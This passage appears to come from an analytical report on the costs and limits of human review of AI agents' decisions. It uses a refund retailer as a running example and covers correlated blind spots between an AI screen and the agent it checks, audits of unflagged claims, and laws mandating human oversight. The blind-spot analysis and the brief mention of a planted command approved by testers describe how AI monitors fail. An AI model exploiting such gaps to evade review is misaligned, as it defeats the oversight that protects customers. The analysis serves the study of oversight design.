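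The agents and the screen can also share blind spots, which is worse for the retailer because the screen then flags a smaller share of errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, especially if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Auto mode's classifier is normally a Claude model reviewing another Claude model's work. Withholding the agent's explanations may help, but it can't remove a misunderstanding that both models learned in training. Buying the screen from a different developer should reduce the overlap, though perhaps by less as models improve.

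Adding more screens has the same limitation. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that if every screen relies on the same incomplete picture of the items, adding more cannot reduce the error rate below a certain floor. Agreement among the screens also can't show whether they are right, because five screens that misread the returns policy in the same way will still agree.

### If reviewers lose their skill

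People who see only flagged claims may gradually lose the ability to spot other kinds of error. If their detection rate on flagged claims falls from 70% to 40%, they catch 64 errors a week instead of 112, and the firm's gain falls to about $6,600. The arrangement remains profitable until the rate falls below about 6%, so the firm again sees little warning in its weekly accounts.

It is hard to say how likely reviewers are to lose their skill, because they get less practice with ordinary claims but far more with faulty ones. A lack of staff may be a bigger problem, as it can be with sampling plans. Reviewing for 23 hours a week is a part-time job, and a return to full review would take 500 hours a week.

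### Why people still need to check unflagged claims

If people see only flagged claims, the firm can't tell from their corrections whether the screen is working. Suppose corrections fall from 112 a week to 42. The screen may be flagging 30% of errors instead of 80%, or the agents may be getting 0.75% of claims wrong instead of 2%. Either way, reviewers would see about 350 flagged claims a week with 60 errors among them, but 140 unflagged errors a week would reach customers in the first case and 15 in the second.

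Chang and Zhang show that checking only flagged items reveals little about how many errors a screen misses. Even if the retailer's reviewers were perfect and confirmed all 160 errors that the screen flagged, those results alone would be consistent with the screen catching anywhere from 1.6% to 100% of errors. The low figure would mean that every unflagged claim was wrong, which is implausible, but only an assumption or a check of unflagged claims can rule it out.

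In one example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 scientific papers for experts to read, and the experts accept 120. The experts' decisions alone show only that the AI reviewers find between 13% and 100% of the acceptable papers, because nobody reads the other 800. The overlap between the AI reviewers' picks narrows this range. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer does not pick, the first alone picks 30, the second alone picks 30, and both pick six. By the capture-recapture formula, at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers go unread, so the AI reviewers find at most 44%. This assumes that an acceptable paper picked by one AI reviewer is no less likely than other acceptable papers to be picked by another.

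Without such assumptions, someone has to read a random sample of the papers that the AI reviewers left out. Reading 192 of the 800 would be enough to estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't require a larger sample.

The retailer could have people check 200 randomly chosen unflagged claims a week for $400, about 3% of what it gains from screening. The checks would directly prevent only about $70 of losses, but they would show whether corrections fell because the screen got worse or because the agents improved. Over four weeks, reviewers would find about eight errors in the first case and about one in the second. Checking ordinary claims would also keep reviewers in practice.

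This audit can also fail if reviewers miss the same errors as the screen, because they won't find those errors in a sample of any size. The auditor therefore needs to check some of the sampled claims against information that neither the screen nor the first reviewer had, for example by calling the customer or asking the courier. Those checks would cost more than $2 each, so the retailer might do 20 a week instead of 200.

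## Rules that set a minimum of human review

A retailer that counts only its own losses has little reason to pay for checks that mostly protect its customers, so lawmakers sometimes require human review. Their rules differ in what they specify, and a firm under cost pressure can spend less on whatever a rule leaves open.

| What the rule fixes | Example | What it leaves open | Status in late 2026 |
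|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a human | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Time and detection rate | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Presence of a human | GDPR, Article 22 | Time and detection rate | In force since 2018 |
| A qualified decision-maker | California's law on medical denials | Time per decision | In force since January 2025 |
| Review rate | US law on scanning inbound containers | How closely anyone studies the image | Law since 2007, with repeated extensions |
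| Workload | US cap of 100 cytology slides a day | What the reader does with the time | In force |
| A measured result | Minimum test scores for US laboratories | How the laboratory reaches the score | In force |

### A human somewhere in the process

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a general review rate or a minimum time per decision.

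These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. An agent that decides refunds probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so these duties wouldn't apply to the retailer even after they start.

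Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A firm can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a person who approves whatever the machine produces. The EU's highest court made the rule harder to avoid this way in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw on it heavily.

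Other governments have tried stronger wording. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition. Requiring "meaningful" review at least rules out approving everything unread, but to enforce the rule, someone has to prove that reviewers did that.

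### A qualified person for each refusal

California's Senate Bill 1120 covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software can't refuse, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history and the recommendation of the provider who requested the treatment.

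The insurer can still let software approve care, so the law concentrates review on the decisions that the firm has least reason to review. In the refund example, each wrongly refused claim costs $400 in total, of which the retailer bears $40. Checking all 5,000 refusals a week for three minutes each would cost the retailer $10,000 and prevent 70 errors. The retailer would lose $7,200 a week by doing this, but counting everyone's losses, the checks would save $18,000 more than they cost.

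But the law sets no minimum time for a review. Cigna's doctors were qualified too, and they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. A regulator or lawyer can test whether the reviewer considered the patient's history, as the law requires, but only once somebody investigates.

### Scanning every shipping container

The United States has tried to require scanning of every shipping container that enters its ports, now about 12 million a year. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials feared that terrorists might hide a nuclear weapon in one. In 2006 Congress ordered a pilot program to scan containers at foreign ports, and planned to expand it only once the equipment worked overseas, gave few false alarms and didn't slow trade much.

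A year later, Congress dropped those preconditions and set a deadline. *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars any container loaded abroad on or after July 1, 2012 from entering the country unless a foreign port has scanned it for radiation and taken an image of its contents. The old preconditions became grounds for delay. The Secretary of Homeland Security can postpone the deadline by two years at a time after certifying that at least two of six problems exist, such as too many false alarms or a significant effect on trade.

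Heritage Foundation's *Scanning for Common Sense* reports that the pilot showed full scanning was feasible at Qasim in Pakistan, a low-volume port, but raised serious questions about costs and delays at larger ones. Human review was part of the difficulty. According to Defense Daily's *Technology Still Lacking To Automatically Find Threats In Shipping Containers*, a customs official told Congress that no software could pick out threats automatically, so people had to read the images, which would slow trade.

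By 2009 the Department of Homeland Security knew it would miss the target. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department planned to stay within the law by giving every foreign port an extension, and that the customs agency had done no cost-benefit analysis. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reports that Secretary Janet Napolitano told Congress in May 2012 that scanning would hurt trade and that foreign ports lacked the space. Her successor postponed the deadline again in 2014 and objected strongly to the requirement. A third extension moved the deadline to 2018.

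The Congressional Budget Office worked out the cost in its 2016 report *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. It reported that officers scanned every arriving container for radiation but took images of only about 5%, the ones they considered high-risk.

| Policy | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keep imaging about 5% | $1.3 billion |
| Image all containers at 453 foreign ports | $22–32 billion |
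| Image all containers at the 121 busiest foreign ports | $12–22 billion |
| Image all containers on arrival in the US | $4–8 billion more than now |

The last option is much cheaper, but a bomb could go off in an American port before anyone scanned the container. Scanning at all 453 foreign ports would cost roughly $2–3 billion a year more than the existing policy. If a nuclear explosion did $1 trillion of damage, scanning would have to cut the yearly chance of one by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to pay for itself. CBO couldn't say how much scanning would reduce smuggling, because smugglers might switch to trucks, tunnels or private yachts.

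Supporters of the mandate blame the department as well as the technology. FreightWaves quotes Representative Janice Hahn's argument that vendors won't invest in better scanners while officials keep disparaging the idea. She may be right, since a deadline that always moves gives nobody a reason to prepare. The requirement is still in the code, with a 2012 deadline.

Congress has since set a similar goal for land borders. A 2021 law required the customs agency to plan for scanning all passenger vehicles, commercial vehicles and freight trains by 2027. Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026) reports that between 2020 and 2024 the scanning rate rose from 2% to 8% for passenger vehicles and from 16% to 27% for commercial ones. GAO (2025) reports that 52 of 153 planned large scanners were fully working as of February 2025. The agency also had a target of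 inspecting 100% of high-risk cargo but hadn't clearly defined "high-risk". When an organisation defines the category itself, it can meet such a target by narrowing the definition.

### The limit of 100 slides a day

American rules on cytology, the study of cells under a microscope, limit how fast people work. They apply mainly to the Pap test, in which a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cervical cells for signs of cancer. In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed "Pap mills", cheap laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, says the article helped bring about a 1988 law and a cap on daily slides. Before the law, some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

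The current regulation (eCFR) allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Someone who works four hours may examine up to 50. This works out to an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Supervisors must also set a limit for each person based on their results, and reconsider it every six months. The limit of 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target.

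Three further checks supplement the cap. A supervisor confirms every Pap slide that looks abnormal. A second person rereads at least 10% of the cases that looked normal, including some from high-risk patients, before the laboratory reports them. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious abnormality, the laboratory rechecks her normal slides from the previous five years.

#### Compliance

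Robert Bredt, a laboratory director and inspector, told Paxton that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had a personal limit of 100, the maximum. He said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff working too fast. Laboratories checked the daily total but didn't divide it by the hours worked, so a violation came as a complete surprise to them. In 2024, federal inspectors were still citing laboratories that had no procedure for recording those hours.

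New machines made the cap harder to apply. In 2003 regulators approved a device that points the reader to suspicious parts of a slide, and they allowed 200 slides a day with it. Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed for years about how to count a slide that someone examined first with the machine and then in full. In 2010 regulators decided to count the first look as half a slide and both together as one and a half. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes newer software that collects the relevant cells into a gallery, so a fixed number of slides is becoming a worse measure of how much work a person did.

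Some states call for more time per slide. California limited Pap slides to 80 a day when Paxton wrote, and *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), from the Wadsworth Center, New York's public health laboratory, also contains a limit of 80.

#### Results

Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on cytology, believes the workload limits are a key reason that quality rose after 1988. This is an expert's judgement rather than a controlled comparison, and laboratories also changed their slides and added virus tests over the same period. Moriarty says nobody had scientific backing for a limit of 100 slides a day. Still, it is plausible that the limits helped, because studies had found that people detect less as their workload rises. If readers caught 80% of abnormal slides at 100 a day and followed the search curve used for the retailer, they would catch 55% at 200 a day.

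The 10% recheck seems to have done much less. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite a trial in which rereading found only 30% of the mildest abnormalities that the first reader had missed, and none of the more serious ones. At that rate, rereading a random tenth of normal slides would catch about 3% of the mildest missed abnormalities. Choosing slides from high-risk patients should improve on that, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* allows a laboratory to fill half of the 10% with slides it has already double-checked because the patients were high-risk.

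Weak rechecks also make laboratories look better than they are. Suppose 100 slides are abnormal and the first reader finds 80. Rereading all the slides the first reader called normal would turn up six of the other 20, so the laboratory would calculate a detection rate of 80 out of 86, or 93%. Renshaw and colleagues report that most American laboratories claimed detection rates well over 95%, while large blinded studies found rates of around 80%.

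Laboratories in Canada and Britain have used a better method. A second person looks at each slide for a minute or so before the full reading, and neither reader knows what the other decided. The laboratory estimates how good the quick look is from the share it caught of the slides that the full reader called abnormal. If it caught half of those and also found ten that the full reader missed, the full reader probably missed about 20 in total. In the Canadian laboratory that Renshaw and colleagues studied, individual readers' detection rates ranged from 64% to 100%, and a shared cap of 100 slides does not account for that difference.

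American laboratories also face rules about results. In bacteriology, for instance, federal regulations (eCFR) count a score below 80% on an outside test as unsatisfactory. Cytotechnologists take outside tests too, but Moriarty thinks these mostly made people better at taking the test. The test slides have to be clear enough for most experts to agree on, and ordinary slides often aren't.

### How a cost-minimising firm complies

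Suppose lawmakers applied rules like these to the retailer. If opening a claim takes half a minute, all claims look equally risky and the retailer counts only its own $120 loss, then without a law the retailer would have people check no claims.

| Rule | Cheapest response | Reviewer hours a week | Errors caught a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every decision | Approve each claim in 1.2 seconds | 3.3 | About 0 |
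| Nobody checks more than 160 claims a day | Check no claims | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | Check every claim for three minutes | 500 | 140 |
| At most 60 errors a week reach customers | Screen by software, then check flagged claims for eight minutes | 61 | About 154 |

A coverage rule alone costs the retailer $133 a week and achieves nothing. A workload cap alone makes each check more expensive, which gives the retailer another reason to avoid checks. The two rules work only together, which helps to explain why the cytology cap did some good. Somebody has to read every slide, so a laboratory can't respond to the cap by reading fewer.

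The rule about results is much cheaper to meet because the retailer can use the automated screen. A law that also required three minutes of human review per claim would cost the retailer about $17,000 more a week. However, the rule about results is harder to check. The regulator can see who approved a claim and when, but it has to estimate how many errors got through, and the retailer would prefer a low estimate.

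#### Coverage against depth

A firm may respond less cynically and spread its existing reviewers over all the work. If the retailer has 100 reviewer hours a week, its reviewers can spend 36 seconds on each of its 10,000 claims, or three minutes on each if they review only 2,000.

| Use of 100 hours | Errors caught, no start-up time | Errors caught, half-minute start-up |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 claims, 36 seconds each | 43 | 9 |
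| 2,000 random claims, three minutes each | 28 | 28 |
| The 2,000 missing-parcel disputes, three minutes each | 84 | 84 |

If reviewers can start searching immediately, a coverage rule catches more errors than random checks, because the first seconds of a search are the most productive. If they need half a minute to open each claim, they have only six seconds left to search, and the rule cuts the number of errors they catch by two-thirds. The two policies catch the same number of errors when opening a claim takes about 15 seconds.

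The rule most harms a firm that already knows where its errors are. Reviewers who concentrate on the missing-parcel disputes catch 84 errors, but the same reviewers spread over everything would catch only 43 or 9. Customs officers also concentrate their effort when they image only the containers they consider high-risk.

The case for coverage is stronger where a firm's own interests influence which items it chooses to review. The retailer would rather check payments than refusals, and a rule that includes refusals at least means someone sees them. Coverage also helps against people who learn which items go unchecked. For example, smugglers have a reason to use trusted shippers if they know that those shippers' containers skip the scanner.

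### The dispute over mandates

Green makes the most serious objection. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what oversight policies require, and the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable. Agencies and vendors gain a false sense of security, and the low-level staff who approve the output take the blame for errors.

The refund example shows how this could happen. Suppose the retailer's staff used to decide claims and got 1% wrong, or 100 a week, while agents get 200 a week wrong. Lawmakers who believe that reviewers catch 70% of errors would expect only 60 to reach customers, and might approve the agents. If reviewers really catch 30%, 140 errors get through and customers are worse off than before. The agents are an improvement only if reviewers catch more than half of the errors, and oversight laws rarely require anyone to measure the share they catch.

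Green proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then review and approve the plan. A system that violates rights or is untrustworthy should fail this test even with a human involved, but Green doesn't conclude that governments should drop human oversight or ban algorithms. The process would be slow, and an agency whose agents get a new model every few months might have to repeat it often.

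Anthropic objects to a narrower kind of rule, one that requires people to approve every action. In a passage quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, the company argues that such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would lose business from the friction, but its experiment with a planted command supports the argument, since 86% of the testers approved the command. The company also accepts in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that less human oversight gives agents more room to misread what users want. The objection is strongest for harmless, frequent actions and much weaker for an irreversible bank transfer.

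Passi and Singh also doubt that approval prompts amount to oversight, but they draw a more demanding conclusion. They argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Otherwise the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure that other people's choices caused. Passi and Singh want any mandate to come with dedicated time, training and staffing, and they argue that good judgement requires some friction. They don't say how much time is enough, and a firm under cost pressure would try to reduce that time.

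Defenders of mandates can accept most of this and still want a minimum, because firms ignore losses that fall on other people. In the retailer's case, those losses are $180 per error. A named reviewer also gives outsiders someone to question. The lawyer who exposed the foreclosure affidavits was able to because the law required a person to sign them, even though that person hadn't read the files.

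People may also need access to a human to challenge a decision. Green acknowledges that automated decisions threaten due process when nobody can inspect or contest them, and that some judgements depend on a person's circumstances. Review on request also costs little. If a tenth of the customers whom the retailer wrongly refuses ask for a person, along with 1% of those it rightly refuses, it receives 59 requests a week, ten of which involve an error. That error rate of 17% is far above the break-even rate, even for a retailer that counts only its own loss. However, review on request misses the other 90 wrongly refused customers, who never ask.

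Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without a mandate. A token human check does harm if it gets a faulty system approved that a government would otherwise reject. But if a firm would use its agents anyway, even a weak check may catch some errors. Private firms seldom need permission to automate a refund, so Green's argument seems stronger for public agencies than for the retailer.

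### What would make a minimum hold

The most direct remedy is to make firms report their detection rate, measured with seeded errors. If the retailer seeded 1,200 errors a quarter, checking them would cost about $2,400 and would measure a 70% detection rate to within about three percentage points. But a firm that writes its own test will be tempted to make it easy, as Moriarty's complaint about test slides suggests. A regulator or an outside auditor should therefore supply the errors, base them on real mistakes and replace them often, though this would add to the cost.

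A minimum review time or a workload cap is easier to enforce because a computer can record it. It removes the reward for rushing, but it can't make reviewers pay attention, since they can leave a claim open while doing something else. It also keeps better tools from speeding up review until regulators revise the number. Adjusting each reviewer's limit to their measured detection rate would solve part of this, as long as supervisors don't set almost everyone's limit at the maximum.

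Random audits can find what the firm's own records leave out. Auditing 500 randomly chosen approved claims a week, at three minutes each, would cost $1,000 a week but find only about two errors. The auditor also needs a legal right to the records. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of 613 Pap tests that might have missed cancer. Experts reread the slides mixed in with others, without knowing which were which. Laboratories refused or were unable to hand over part of the material, and the experts received only 431 of the 613.

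Rules can also require more review after an error, as the five-year look-back in cytology does. If an audit finds a serious mistake, the retailer might have to reopen similar claims from the past month. Reopening claims repairs some of the harm, but it requires spare reviewers and gives staff a reason not to record mistakes.

The penalty for breaking a limit also has to be large enough to deter it. American laboratories that exceed the slide cap have to reread all of that day's slides. Suppose one of the retailer's reviewers does two days' work in one, which saves $320 in wages. Redoing the work properly would cost $640, so breaking the limit pays unless inspectors catch it at least half the time. Adding a $6,400 fine would lower that threshold to about one time in 22.

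Under liability, the firm can choose its own methods, and administration costs little when errors are rare. But customers have to trace their losses to the firm, and if they trace only one error in ten, full review isn't worthwhile for the firm. If the law also required the retailer to give reasons for each refusal and keep the records, and customers then traced one error in four, liability would add $45 to the firm's loss. The total would be $165, enough to make full review worthwhile. Small firms that can't pay damages would need insurance.

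A default rule could combine these measures. The retailer would have to check every claim for at least three minutes unless tests by an outside auditor showed that no more than 60 errors a week were getting through. It could then use any mix of people and software that stayed within the limit, but would return to full review if it failed a later test. Because the default costs $20,000 a week, the retailer would have a strong reason to pay for honest measurement, but an equally strong reason to influence the auditor. The regulator should therefore choose the auditor and bill the retailer.
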